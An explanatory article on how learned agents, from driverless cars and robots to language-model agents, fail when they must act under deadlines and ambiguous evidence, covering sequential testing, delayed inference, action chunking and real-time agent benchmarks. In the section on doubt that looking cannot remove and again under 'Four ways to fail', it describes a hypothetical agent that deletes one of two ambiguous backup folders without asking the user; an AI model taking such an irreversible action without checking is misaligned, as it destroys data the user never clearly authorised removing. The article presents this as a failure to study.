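# Failure modes of learned AI agents under time pressure and ambiguous evidence

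## What do time pressure and ambiguous evidence do to a decision?

A learned agent chooses its actions using a policy trained on data or reward, unlike older controllers, which follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Examples include the software that steers a driverless car and language-model agents, in which a large language model picks the next step, such as a command to run or a page to open. Both often have to act before the evidence is clear and while the situation is changing, and some of their errors recur whenever the circumstances do. Judging which of those errors a better agent would have avoided requires knowing how well any decision-maker could have done in the time available.

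Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its camera picks up something low and pale in the lane 60 metres ahead, which may be a plastic bag or a lump of concrete. The car should brake for concrete but drive on for a bag, since braking hard risks a collision with the car behind. On a dry road it needs about 29 metres to stop (at 7 m/s²), so it can travel another 31 metres before it must brake. That takes just over 1.5 seconds, enough time for about fifteen camera frames at ten frames per second.

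An agent is under time pressure when further computation or observation lowers the value of its action, because the situation changes or a deadline passes. For a car deciding whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a piece of concrete, each extra look uses up two metres of road. The car's evidence is also ambiguous, because its observations fit two or more states of the world that call for different actions. Doubt about whether the bag is white or grey wouldn't count, because the car would act the same either way. The agent's errors can be systematic, recurring in the same kind of situation, or they can vary from run to run. Repetition averages out only the errors that vary. If a policy mistakes concrete for plastic whenever the sun is low, every car running it will make that mistake on the same afternoon.

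### Adding up evidence until it suffices

Gathering more evidence makes a decision more reliable but delays it, which is the speed-accuracy trade-off. The standard treatment goes back to the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test chooses between two hypotheses as observations arrive one at a time. After each observation, it divides the probability of everything seen so far under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. The test stops and accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio rises above an upper threshold, or the second if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise, it takes another observation.

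Suppose each observation favours the true hypothesis with probability 0.6 and the false one with probability 0.4, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. An observation for "concrete" then multiplies the odds of concrete by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an observation for "bag" divides them by 1.5. Opposite observations cancel, so the odds depend only on the lead, which is the number of observations for one side minus the number for the other. Wald's test stops when the lead reaches some number *k*.

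The lead moves up and down like the fortune of a gambler who stakes one coin at a time, so the formulas for the gambler's chances apply. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the closed form in *First Step Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives the probability of reaching the right threshold before the wrong one:

(1 − (*q*/*p*)^*k*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)^(2*k*)) = 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)^*k*)

For *k* = 3 this is 27/35, or about 77%. Meyer (2003) calculates the expected length of a betting game by dividing the expected final gain by the expected gain per step, and the same method gives the average number of observations here. Each observation moves the lead towards the truth by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The test ends at +3 in 77% of cases and at −3 in the other 23%, so the expected final lead is about 1.63, and the test takes an average of 1.63/0.2, or about 8, observations. The same calculation for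 a lead of 8 gives about 96% accuracy after an average of about 37 observations.

The last two columns of the table below combine errors and waiting into one expected total loss, measured in observations. A mistake counts as 60 observations in one column and 400 in the other.

| Lead required | Accuracy | Average observations | Total cost, mistake = 60 | Total cost, mistake = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
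| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 | 30 | 200 |
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 25 | 161 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 | 22 | 100 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 | 26 | 66 |
| 8 | 96% | 37 | 39 | 52 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 | 49 | 55 |

When a mistake is as bad as a delay of 400 observations, it is best to wait for a lead of 8. If more time pressure makes a mistake only as bad as a delay of 60 observations, the best available policy is to wait for a lead of 3, which leads to the wrong choice in 23% of cases. The careful agent that still waits for a lead of 8 now does worse than if it had tossed a coin at the start, because the delay of 37 observations outweighs the benefit of making fewer errors.

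In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of all tests with the same error rates, so no other stopping rule can be faster on average without making more errors. An agent that always took exactly 37 observations and then followed the majority would be right about 89% of the time, against 96% for Wald's test with an average of 37. The test does better because it stops early on clear cases and takes more observations on ambiguous ones. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues applied this result to the psychology of two-way choices. They showed that five of six current models reduce to a continuous version of Wald's test, and that some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the reward per unit of time.

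### What a deadline does to the threshold

The car has time for fifteen looks. If each is as informative as in the example, a rule that waits for a lead of 8 will still be undecided after the fifteenth look in about 85% of cases, while a rule that waits for a lead of 3 will have finished in about 90%. If there is no penalty for looking until the deadline, the most accurate policy is to use all fifteen looks and go with the majority, which is right about 79% of the time. The deadline makes the remaining 21% of errors unavoidable. If an agent errs in 30% of such cases, only the additional nine percentage points are a failure of the agent. Separating avoidable from unavoidable errors therefore requires knowing what accuracy was achievable in the time available, as well as the agent's error rate.

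In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu worked out the best policy for choosing between two hypotheses when delay, wrong answers and missed deadlines all carry penalties. The policy keeps observing as long as its probability for one hypothesis stays inside a window around one half. They proved that this window never widens as time passes, and that it closes at some point if a deadline is certain to come. At the last chance to answer, the window is closed because answering on any evidence is better than missing the deadline. One step earlier, another observation is worth making only if it will improve the odds of a correct answer enough to justify the delay, which is true only when the hypotheses are nearly tied. A step before that, there is more room for improvement, so the window is wider.

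In the simulations, the agent kept gathering evidence while its belief stayed inside a window. A larger penalty for time narrowed this window towards the middle, and an earlier deadline closed it sooner. Uncertainty about the deadline also closed it sooner, because the deadline might then arrive earlier than expected. So an agent with a poor estimate of how long it has should answer earlier, and less accurately, than one with a good estimate.

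Two assumptions in the proof matter for machines. The first is that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a mistake, which is what a blind guess would incur on average. If the penalty for missing it is smaller, the agent may do better to let the time run out, and the window can then widen with time. That may well be true of an assistant that drafts e-mail, but not of a car that keeps rolling while the agent decides. The second assumption is that the deadline is independent of what the agent is trying to find out. On the road it often isn't, because a child at the kerb leaves less time than a post does. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies a problem of this type, in which a reward has one of two values fixed in advance, the observer does not know which, and the reward stays available for a random time that depends on its value. In such a problem, the fact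 that the deadline has not yet arrived is evidence.

A falling threshold has a consequence that is easy to misread in test logs. Late answers rest on less net evidence than early ones, as Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, point out, so even an ideal agent is less accurate on the cases where it took longest. (People lower their thresholds too, and do it faster when deliberation costs more, according to *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*.)

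### Doubt that looking removes, and doubt that it does not

Looking again often adds little or no information, although the discussion so far has assumed that every look adds some. If glare obscures an object in the same way in every frame, fifteen frames are worth little more than one. Similarly, if a user tells a language-model agent to delete "the old backups" and two folders fit the description, the agent can't work out which one to delete by rereading the instruction, because only the user knows which folder they meant.

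Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, computed how time pressure and ambiguous evidence change the best policy. Their decision-maker is a financial adviser who watches an asset tick up or down, recommends buying or selling it, and moves on to the next asset after a delay. To earn as much as possible per unit of time, the adviser must choose how large a lead one direction needs over the other before making a recommendation. When every asset ticks in its true direction with probability 0.7 and the delay lasts as long as 150 observations, the best lead is 5. When the delay is 50 observations, the best lead falls to 3, because the next asset arrives sooner and the adviser gives up more potential earnings by continuing to watch the current one. When the ticks are pure noise, the best lead is 0, so the adviser should guess immediately because watching provides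 no useful information.

The harder case is a mixture in which half the assets are informative, half are noise, and the agent can't tell from the outside which are which. Here the best policy requires a lead of 4 at first, then gradually less, and none by the 44th observation. The requirement falls because a long stretch without a clear lead is a sign that the asset is noisy, not because of a deadline or a fee per observation. A lead of 2 makes the favoured side about 67% likely after four observations, but only about 51% likely after forty. If the agent knew that every asset was informative, a lead of 2 would mean 84% at either time.

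So an agent that counts evidence but ignores how long it took to arrive will be overconfident in the cases where it has struggled. Still, standards should not always relax as time goes on. When Malhotra and colleagues mixed very easy cases (ticks right 95% of the time) with moderately hard ones (60%), the best lead rose from 4 to 6. A slow start shows that a case is probably one of the hard ones, and in that mixture it is still worth waiting for more evidence on those.

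The adviser could also pass, that is, skip the asset without a recommendation and move on after a shorter delay. When all cases are equally hard, passing is never worthwhile, because the next case will need just as much work. In the mixture of informative and noisy assets, passing becomes the best choice after a long wait has produced little evidence, provided the delay for passing is short enough. The policy sometimes passes when that delay is 20 observations, but when it is 40, the policy always answers before passing becomes worthwhile.

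### Thinking takes time too

In these models, only observation takes time. Real agents also spend time on deliberation, the computation between receiving an observation and committing to an action. Three older ideas describe how agents should use that time.

Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's term for rational choice under limits of information, time and computing capacity. Simon argued that no organism could survey every option and pick the best, as economists assumed. He proposed that agents instead "satisfice", meaning they search only until they find an option that is good enough. On this view, a decision should be judged relative to the limits the agent faced when making it.

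The value of computation is the expected improvement in an agent's choice of action from computing further, minus the loss caused by the delay. Eric Horvitz developed the idea in artificial intelligence from the late 1980s, as did Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. When no available computation has a positive value, the agent should act. Estimating this value is itself a computation, so practical systems approximate it, and a crude approximation can fail badly. In the worked example, an agent that looks only one observation ahead has a lead of 1 after the first observation. The next observation will bring the lead to 2 or back to 0, and neither outcome would give the agent a reason to prefer the other side. It therefore estimates the value of another observation as zero and stops at 60% accuracy, even though several more observations together would have had a high value.

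An anytime algorithm, a term from Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, can return an answer whenever it is interrupted, and the expected quality of that answer rises the longer the algorithm runs. Counting the observations that favor each option and naming the current leader is an anytime algorithm. In the example, it is right 60% of the time after one observation, 68% after five, 79% after 15 and 89% after 37. A designer who knows this curve can decide in advance how long to let it run. A procedure that gives an answer only when it finishes doesn't allow this choice, and all its work is lost if the deadline comes first.

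### Four ways to fail

An agent can miss the deadline for acting, in which case the default action happens instead. For example, a car stays on its course at 20 metres per second, or a program repeats its last command. This can happen because the agent's decision threshold is too high or because its computation is too slow for the situation.

An agent can act on a stale state, an observation that no longer describes the world when the action takes effect. Wald's test assumes that the true state does not change while evidence comes in. Suppose a pedestrian starts to walk when the running total of evidence favours "standing" by 2. If each new look shifts the total towards "walking" by 0.2 on average, it takes about ten looks to return to zero. At ten frames a second, the test keeps favouring "standing" for about a second after the pedestrian has started to walk.

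An agent can act in time and on current information but still misread that information. Some of these errors are unavoidable, as the table shows. The avoidable ones come from stopping too early or giving the evidence the wrong weight. For example, an agent that treats each observation as 80% reliable when it is really 60% reliable will be over 98% confident once the lead reaches 3, but it will be right only 77% of the time. This is a calibration failure, and it also affects any later safeguard that relies on the agent's confidence.

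An agent can also fail to wait or ask when it could have done either. The agent with the two backup folders deletes one, though asking would have taken only a minute. The car could have slowed gently when it first detected the object. At 10 metres per second it needs only about 7 metres to stop, so slowing early lets it observe the object many more times from closer up, with only a small delay if the object turns out to be a bag. An agent cannot do this if its designers gave it only "brake" and "drive on" to choose between.

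## What goes wrong when the world moves while the agent computes?

Missed deadlines and stale states both come from the time that passes between an observation and the action based on it. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to choose, leaves that time out. It treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The next state arrives only after the agent picks an action. In code, the simulator advances one step each time the agent's program calls it and stays paused otherwise. A network that takes an hour to choose each action therefore scores the same as one that chooses the same actions in a millisecond.

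A standard Markov decision process, in which the environment stays still until the agent acts, suits a board game without a clock. For tasks where the environment keeps changing while the agent computes, *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) uses an asynchronous Markov decision process, which adds a default policy to the standard one. This policy, which the agent can't change, supplies the action on every step for which the agent has none of its own ready.

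Suppose the environment steps every 0.1 seconds and the agent's network needs 0.5 seconds for inference, the computation that turns an observation into an action. The agent receives an observation at time 0 and starts computing. The environment applies the default action at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. The agent's own action takes effect at 0.5 seconds, five steps after the observation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. If the agent then takes a new observation and starts over, it chooses the action on only one step in five, and that action is based on old information.

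### Where the lost reward goes

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than an ideal policy that picks the best action at every step without delay. Riemer and colleagues proved that regret in an asynchronous task is the sum of three parts. In the table, *T* is the running time, *e* is the length of an environment step, *g* is the time between the agent's own actions, and *k* is the inference time in environment steps, rounded up. *p* is the probability of the most likely next state in the situation where the next state is hardest to predict. This version of the formulas assumes that all durations are fixed, and it holds up to a constant factor.

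| Part of the regret | Source | Growth in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Trying out actions before knowing which are good | At least √(*T*/*g*) |
| Inaction | Steps on which the default policy acts | (*T*/*g*) × (*g* − *e*)/*e* |
| Delay | Actions chosen for a state that has since changed | At least (*T*/*g*) × (1 − *p*^*k*) |

Learning regret can grow as slowly as the square root of the number of actions, so the reward lost per second can fall with experience. Inaction and delay regret grow in proportion to time, so in the worst case an agent that has finished learning keeps losing reward at the same rate for as long as it runs.

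Riemer and colleagues proved the bound for inaction using a world with two states, one worth a point per step and the other worth nothing. Anything the agent does leads to the good state, and the default action leads to the bad one. In the example, the agent acts twice a second and there are (0.5 − 0.1)/0.1 = 4 default steps for each of its actions, so it loses 8 of the 10 points available each second.

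The bound for delay comes from an environment whose many states form a ring. Each state has its own correct action, which earns a point, and every other action, including the default, earns nothing. Whatever the agent does, the world stays in the same state with probability *p* on each step and otherwise moves to the next state in the ring. With *p* = 0.95 and an observation five steps old, the agent does best to assume that the state hasn't changed, which is true with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. So it picks the wrong action about 23% of the time even if its network never misreads a state.

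Both worlds are designed to penalize slowness as much as possible, and real tasks usually penalize it less. A car that holds its steering angle for half a second on a straight road is doing roughly the right thing. In the ring, a flawless agent that computes one action at a time earns 1.5 points per second when the default action is to do nothing, but it would earn 7.0 if the default were to repeat its last choice. Most changes in the world also don't affect which action is best, and Riemer and colleagues give a tighter bound that counts only the changes that do. Finally, *p* describes the least predictable situation in the task, which the agent may rarely encounter.

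In other ways, the analysis is too optimistic. Regret is a sum, so the total can obscure one collision among thousands of harmless delays. The proof also assumes that inference time doesn't depend on the state. An agent that deliberates longer over ambiguous evidence breaks this assumption, and its observations are oldest when it most needs fresh ones.

### Why a more accurate network can control worse

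Put two networks into the ring. The small one needs a single step (0.1 seconds) and recognises the state it observed 85% of the time. The large one recognises it 99% of the time but needs five steps. A test that pauses the world would rank the large network far ahead. In a world that keeps moving, with 10 points available each second, they earn the following:

| Agent | Points per second, *p* = 0.95 | Points per second, *p* = 0.99 |
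|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8.08 | 8.42 |
| Large network, one copy | 1.53 | 1.88 |
| Large network, five copies taking turns | 7.66 | 9.41 |

A single copy of the large network does badly in both worlds because the agent takes the default action on four steps in five. Running five copies, started 0.1 seconds apart, fixes this. In the less predictable world, the five copies still do worse than the small network, and greater accuracy would not change that, because they would earn only 7.74 even if they never misread a state. In the more predictable world, old information stays true for longer, so the large network benefits from its accuracy.

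Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, measured a similar effect in software that finds cars and pedestrians in street video. The usual test compares a detector's output with the frame it received. Li and colleagues instead compared the detector's most recent finished output with the street as it looked when the output was due. Average precision, a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 100, fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Forecasting how objects would move and choosing better which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Even with unlimited simulated hardware, it reached only 20.3. The best score came from a detector of moderate speed and accuracy. Leaving the processor idle briefly sometimes helped, because it was better to wait for the next frame than to start on one about to be replaced.

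### Running several copies at once

The five copies in the table are an example of staggered inference, which Riemer and colleagues propose as a remedy. It uses as many copies of the network as there are environment steps in the network's longest inference time. The copies must start at different times, because if all five started together, their actions would arrive together and overwrite one another. Riemer and colleagues give two ways to space them. Spacing by the longest inference time keeps the intervals regular, while spacing by the average needs fewer copies but makes the intervals uneven, so the task is harder to learn.

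Tests of staggered inference used Game Boy games running at their normal speed of about 60 frames per second, with "press nothing" as the default action. In *Pokémon Blue*, which waits for the player, an ordinary agent with a 100-million-parameter network acted once every 70 frames. Agents with staggered inference and parallel learning won battles and caught Pokémon faster. Both kinds of agent made about equal progress per button press, so the gain came from pressing more buttons.

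In *Tetris*, the pieces keep falling while the agent computes. The ordinary agent could not beat random play at the delays of networks with a million parameters or more. The staggered agent scored much higher, even at the delay of a billion-parameter network, which is 596 frames or about ten seconds. These runs used a small network with the large networks' delays imposed on it, so they isolate the effect of delay but can't show that a large network would have played better. Both games were played far below human level, and Riemer and colleagues doubt that more intricate policies would tolerate such delays.

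Staggering does not make the observations any more recent. In Atari's *Boxing*, whose computer opponent moves unpredictably, agents struggled to reach human level with a delay of three frames, or 50 milliseconds. In *Krull*, which is more predictable, they beat the human score despite long delays. Hardware also limits staggering. Each copy had its own processor core, and the formula requires about 600 copies at a delay of 596 frames. Copies that shared one graphics processor would compete for its memory.

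### Actions already under way

If the world were fully predictable, *p* would be 1 and delay would in theory do no harm, because an agent could predict the state of the world at the time its action takes effect. That prediction has to account for actions the agent has already chosen but that haven't taken effect yet. For example, when a shower has long pipes, the water temperature changes some time after the tap is turned, so someone who forgets that they just turned the tap will turn it again before the first change reaches them.

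The remedy is to add the pending actions, those chosen but not yet carried out, to the agent's input. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) proved that this makes the task a Markov decision process again. Without the pending actions, an action's effect appears to depend on the agent's policy, which changes throughout training, so learning becomes unstable even in a deterministic environment.

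Pending actions don't combine easily with staggered inference. As Riemer and colleagues point out, when the fifth copy starts computing, the other four are still at work, so the actions it needs to know don't exist yet. Pending actions also help an agent predict its own body more than its surroundings. A robot can use them to work out where its arm will be in 200 milliseconds, but they are little help in predicting the position of a cup that someone else is moving. *EagleVLA* (2026) makes this objection to a method that projects only the robot's own state forward, and adds that the method becomes less effective as inference takes longer. Forecasting the surroundings takes time too. In *Intercepting the Future* (2026), a learned model that predicts how a scene will change adds about 68 milliseconds to a control loop of about 90, so the forecast has to reach further ahead to cover the time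 spent making it.

### Shortcuts through the network

Anokin and colleagues also try to reduce the delay itself. A pipeline lets all the layers of a neural network work at the same time, each on a different observation, so the network produces actions more often. But if five layers need 0.1 seconds each, every action is still based on an observation half a second old. They therefore add connections that skip layers, so that part of the newest observation reaches the output after one layer while older observations go through all five. In the ring world, information one step old is still right with probability 0.95, compared with 0.77 after five steps.

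However, the shortcut gives the newest observation only one layer of processing. If recognising the state takes five layers, the agent gets a fresh observation that it can't interpret. This matters little in a maze, because the walls don't move and the agent only needs to update its own position.

As this would suggest, the results vary by task. On a scale where the same learning method without delay scores 1, agents with the best type of shortcut for each set of tasks averaged 0.96 in two small maze tasks, 0.79 with four simulated walking and hopping robots, and 0.52 in simplified Atari games. One of the robots, HalfCheetah, lost much more than the others. To find out why, Anokin and colleagues trained the shortcut network to imitate a policy that earned about 11,000 points without delay. The copy earned 7,590, about as much as the same network had earned by learning from scratch (7,892),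 which suggests that the network's structure limited its score, rather than the way it learned. All their agents had at most five layers, and every layer took a fixed time, neither of which holds for large models on real hardware.

### Robots that plan in chunks

The delays are longest in robots controlled by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of π0, a three-billion-parameter model that sends 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. On a fast consumer graphics card, it takes 46 milliseconds to process its input before it begins to compute any action.

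The usual answer is action chunking. The model produces a sequence of actions at once, such as 50 commands covering one second, and the robot carries out some or all of them before getting the next sequence. The later actions in a chunk are therefore based on old observations. *REACT* (2026) tested a robot that finished every 50-action chunk before taking a new observation. When asked to pour rice up to a mark, it often kept pouring past the mark, and it succeeded 3% of the time. In a reaction game it took 1,505 milliseconds to respond, about 800 milliseconds longer than people operating the robot by remote control.

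Replacing chunks more often can cause problems when consecutive chunks follow different plans. Suppose one chunk steers the arm over an obstacle and the next, computed from a newer image, steers it underneath. Either plan would work, but switching between them halfway produces a violent jerk, and averaging them sends the arm into the obstacle. Many robots avoid this by stopping after each chunk while the model computes the next. This works if the default action, holding position, is safe, but it makes the robot slow.

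Black and colleagues' real-time chunking computes the next chunk of actions while the robot carries out the current one. If inference takes six steps, the robot will carry out the next six actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The method therefore freezes those six and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The new chunk follows the old one closely just after the frozen part and more loosely further on, where there is time to change course.

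The researchers tested real-time chunking on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match, folding shirts and plugging in a network cable. The 480 trials took 28 hours, and some included an added delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking let the robot complete as much work per minute with the added delay as without it. When the robot stopped between chunks instead, it slowed down steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so violently at either added delay that the emergency stop triggered. However, most of the tasks allowed retries, and the objects mostly stayed where they were. The robot still can't respond to anything new during the frozen steps.

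Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the method works less well at longer delays. On 40 simulated tasks, with a smaller model, its success rate fell from about 75% without delay to about 20% at a delay of 20 steps. The success rate for simply switching to each new chunk when it was ready fell from 61% to between 10 and 12%. The test was harsher than Black and colleagues' in one respect, because the robot carried out all 50 actions of every chunk. Success fell less, from about 70% to 58%, with a small extra network that corrects each action using the latest camera image, though this network can only adjust the plan it is given. Delays of this size do occur. Agouzoul estimates 13 steps for π0 on a slow cloud server reached over a 4G connection, and measured about 405 milliseconds per chunk for the smaller model on an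 older graphics card, which is about 20 steps at 50 commands a second.

In 2026, several groups tried to make robots act on new observations more often. Park and Tulsiani (2026), in *πR²*, changed how a large model generates its action chunks, so that a real arm uses a new observation every 40 milliseconds, about four times as often as before. Others split the model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that moves the robot. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the slow part of UniVLA takes about 319 milliseconds and the fast part about 4.6. With another model, π0.5, communication and control delays still make it hard to sustain 20 commands a second.

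Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, show that a split model trained in the ordinary way controlled a simulated robot no better than a model that ran as one piece. The robot did better when they trained the fast part on outdated scene descriptions paired with current images, as it would receive them in use. Giving the fast part its own view of the scene made the largest difference, raising success from 55.0% to 69.5% over 250 trials. With the split model, their real humanoid succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts to pick up and place an object, compared with 16 of 24 with the unsplit version, but Wang and colleagues attribute that gap to a difference in how the two versions blended overlapping chunks.

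### How much of the failure is due to delay?

Researchers can isolate the effect of delay by changing the delay and keeping the network the same. Comparing slow networks with fast ones can't isolate it, because they also differ in what they have learned. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test that changed only the delay. The robot moved smoothly with about 40 milliseconds between sensing and acting, including 5 for inference. When the researchers artificially raised inference to 60 milliseconds, the same policies jittered and performed much worse.

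Comparisons between different models give more mixed results. In *DynamicManip* (2026), a policy that adapts its amount of computation to the stage of the task was 32.9% faster than an earlier policy trained on the same demonstrations, and its success rate on five tasks with moving objects was 18.4 percentage points higher. In *MotionForge* (2026), the slowest model, at 467 milliseconds, also had the lowest success rate, 1.15%. But neither speed nor size explained how the other models ranked, and a small model called ACT beat every larger one.

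Wang and colleagues tested four sizes of the model, with the part that interprets images and text ranging from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, the unsplit version slowed from 9.7 to 4.1 action updates a second, and its success rates were 64.5, 66.4, 63.6 and 62.7%. Delay may have cancelled out whatever the larger models gained in understanding, or size may not have mattered for these tasks, in which little moved except the robot. With 250 trials per model, differences of a few points could also be chance.

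*VLALagBench* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks had not varied the task, object speed, the way the robot runs its model and the model itself together under controlled delays. Average success rates can hide the effects of delay. *RoboDyna* (2026) ran three models, with mean delays of 109, 156 and 236 milliseconds, through 700 matched trials each. Taking the delay into account changed average success rates only slightly but had a considerably larger effect on which trials succeeded. Delay was especially harmful in tasks that left little time to act, such as sorting an apple before it leaves the conveyor belt.

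## How well do language-model agents act against a running clock?

Language-model agents often take several seconds to act, much longer than the robot controllers above, because they write text before each action. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model trained to reason may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it chooses an action. Most tests of these agents pause the environment while the agent writes, as standard reinforcement learning does.

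Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, measured what this delay costs by running agents on the same tasks under three different clocks.

### Paused, wall and token clocks

On the paused clock, the simulated world freezes while the model computes, as in an ordinary test. On the wall clock, it keeps moving until the model responds, including during any delays caused by the network or a busy server.

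On the token clock, simulated time advances one second for every 64 tokens the model writes. An agent that writes 640 tokens acts ten seconds after its observation, whether the computer took two seconds or a minute to generate them. In general, the delay is *n*/(*Bf*) simulated seconds, where *n* is the number of tokens the agent writes, *f* is the number of observations it gets per simulated second, and *B* is the number of tokens that fill the time between two observations. In the main tests, *f* was 1 and *B* was 64.

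The gap in performance between the paused clock and the wall clock is the total loss from delay. In terms of Riemer and colleagues' analysis of regret, pausing removes the losses from both inaction and delay. The token clock removes the effects of network and hardware differences but still penalizes an agent for reasoning too long. It is only an approximation, because reading a screenshot takes no simulated time, and every token takes the same simulated time even though a huge model usually writes more slowly than a small one.

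The benchmark has 50 tasks. Thirty take place on simulated websites, where an agent might have to book cinema seats while other buyers take them, or win a live auction without bidding over $3,600. The other 20 are games, such as steering a snake to eat five apples. A new screenshot becomes available once per second of simulated time, along with a list of the things the agent can click on. The agent replies with one action, and it never sees the screenshots that were replaced while it was computing. If its reply contains no valid action, the agent waits by default.

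### Most of the success disappears when the world moves

Tang and colleagues tested twelve models using wall-clock time, running each task three times. Nine of the models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write out, and the team ran these at both low and high effort.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44% of the tasks in its best run and about 43% on average at high effort. It succeeded in all three runs on 36% of the tasks, a measure that matters more when an agent gets only one chance.

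Six of the models also ran on the other two clocks. At high effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the 50 tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock in one run (12.7% averaged over three runs). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70%, 34% and 24%, respectively. Claude therefore failed at least 28 tasks on the wall clock that it had completed on the paused clock, so a lack of skill at the tasks can't explain those failures.

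More reasoning helped all six models on the paused clock. On the token clock, it raised Kimi K3 from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude from 44% to 30%. On the wall clock, high reasoning effort lowered the three-run average for six of the nine models, by between 2.7 and 7.3 points. It made almost no difference to the other three, raising their averages by at most 1.3 points, or two extra successes in 150 attempts. Tang and colleagues describe the wall-clock effect as mixed, but their example of an improvement, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's rise from 6% to 8%, comes from the first run only. Averaged over three runs, that model fell from 13.3% to 10.7%.

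Small differences in these results may be due to chance. One task is worth two percentage points in a single run, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 6%, 16% and 18% in three runs with the same settings.

Quick answers were not enough either. The fastest model, Jev, picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning, and took 0.47 seconds per decision. Its reported average is 12%, but that counts as failures the 20 games it never played because it can't take screenshots as input. On the web tasks, it succeeded 20% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did much better, though it took between 3.3 and 4 seconds per decision.

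### How the failed runs went wrong

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, one of the twelve models under test, review the records of all 2,553 failed wall-clock runs and assign each a single main cause. It left 227 unlabelled because the evidence was insufficient or contradictory. It attributed 41% of the remaining 2,326 to three problems with time.

The most common failure was deliberating for too long, at 19%. In Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds per move. It noted the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates. Its first decision took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, so it ran out of time before placing a stone.

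Misjudging whether to act made up 13%. At 26 seconds in a road game called *Highway 404*, GPT-6 Astra detected a gap in the road ahead, with free pavement to its right. It chose to wait one second and crashed at 27.3 seconds.

Losing track of the changing state made up 9%. In one web task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop customers from booking cancelled cruises. It closed both cancelled departures, but an order update after 100 seconds reopened one of them, with 14 places available. The model received a screenshot of the change six seconds later, waited ten seconds and moved on, so customers could still book the cancelled cruise.

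Most of the other failures were unfinished runs (20.6%) or mistakes in operating the interface (15.8%), such as clicking in the wrong place. A run that failed only because the server was slow counted as unfinished, so delay probably caused more than 41% of the failures. The exact shares are uncertain because a model assigned the labels. Automatic checks confirmed that each label matched the official result and cited evidence from the right run, but they couldn't confirm that the label was correct. The model also had to choose a single category when an agent reasoned for too long about an outdated screenshot, a failure that fits two.

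### People do better in games and worse on the web

Tang and colleagues also gave the tasks to 27 people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. Five people attempted each task, using a mouse and keyboard.

| | Web tasks | Games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.3% | 72.0% |
| Best agent | 52.2% | 31.7% |

GPT-6 Astra at high effort was the best agent on the web tasks. Over all 50 tasks, it succeeded in 43% of attempts and people succeeded in 33%, but most of that gap exists because there were more web tasks than games. With equal numbers of each, both would succeed in about 40% of attempts.

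In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People watched continuous motion, but the agents got at most one picture per second, so even an agent that computed instantly could miss an enemy changing direction. Some of the human lead therefore comes from how the agents received observations.

The human result on the web tasks is harder to explain. People succeeded in 11 of 150 attempts, although the tasks were meant to be feasible for them. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, but participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting the clock. They couldn't see the website until the clock started, though, and they didn't get the list of clickable items that the agents received. People who use such websites every day might do much better.

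### How much accuracy is worth giving up for speed?

If delay does this much harm, a faster but less accurate model may be the better choice. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a fighting game and a trading simulation. They got faster responses by using smaller language models and by quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 can double a model's speed with almost no loss of quality. Going to 4 can make it up to four times as fast, but often makes its answers much worse.

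In *Street Fighter*, the win rate first rose as the models got faster, then fell once they lost too much accuracy. An agent that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. The game needs little strategy, so small models could play it well.

The trading simulation replays historical prices second by second. When the gap between buying and selling prices grows wide enough, every agent gets the same information, and those that answer sooner trade at better prices. Accuracy mattered about as much as speed here, because small models often missed patterns in the market and lost money on their quick trades.

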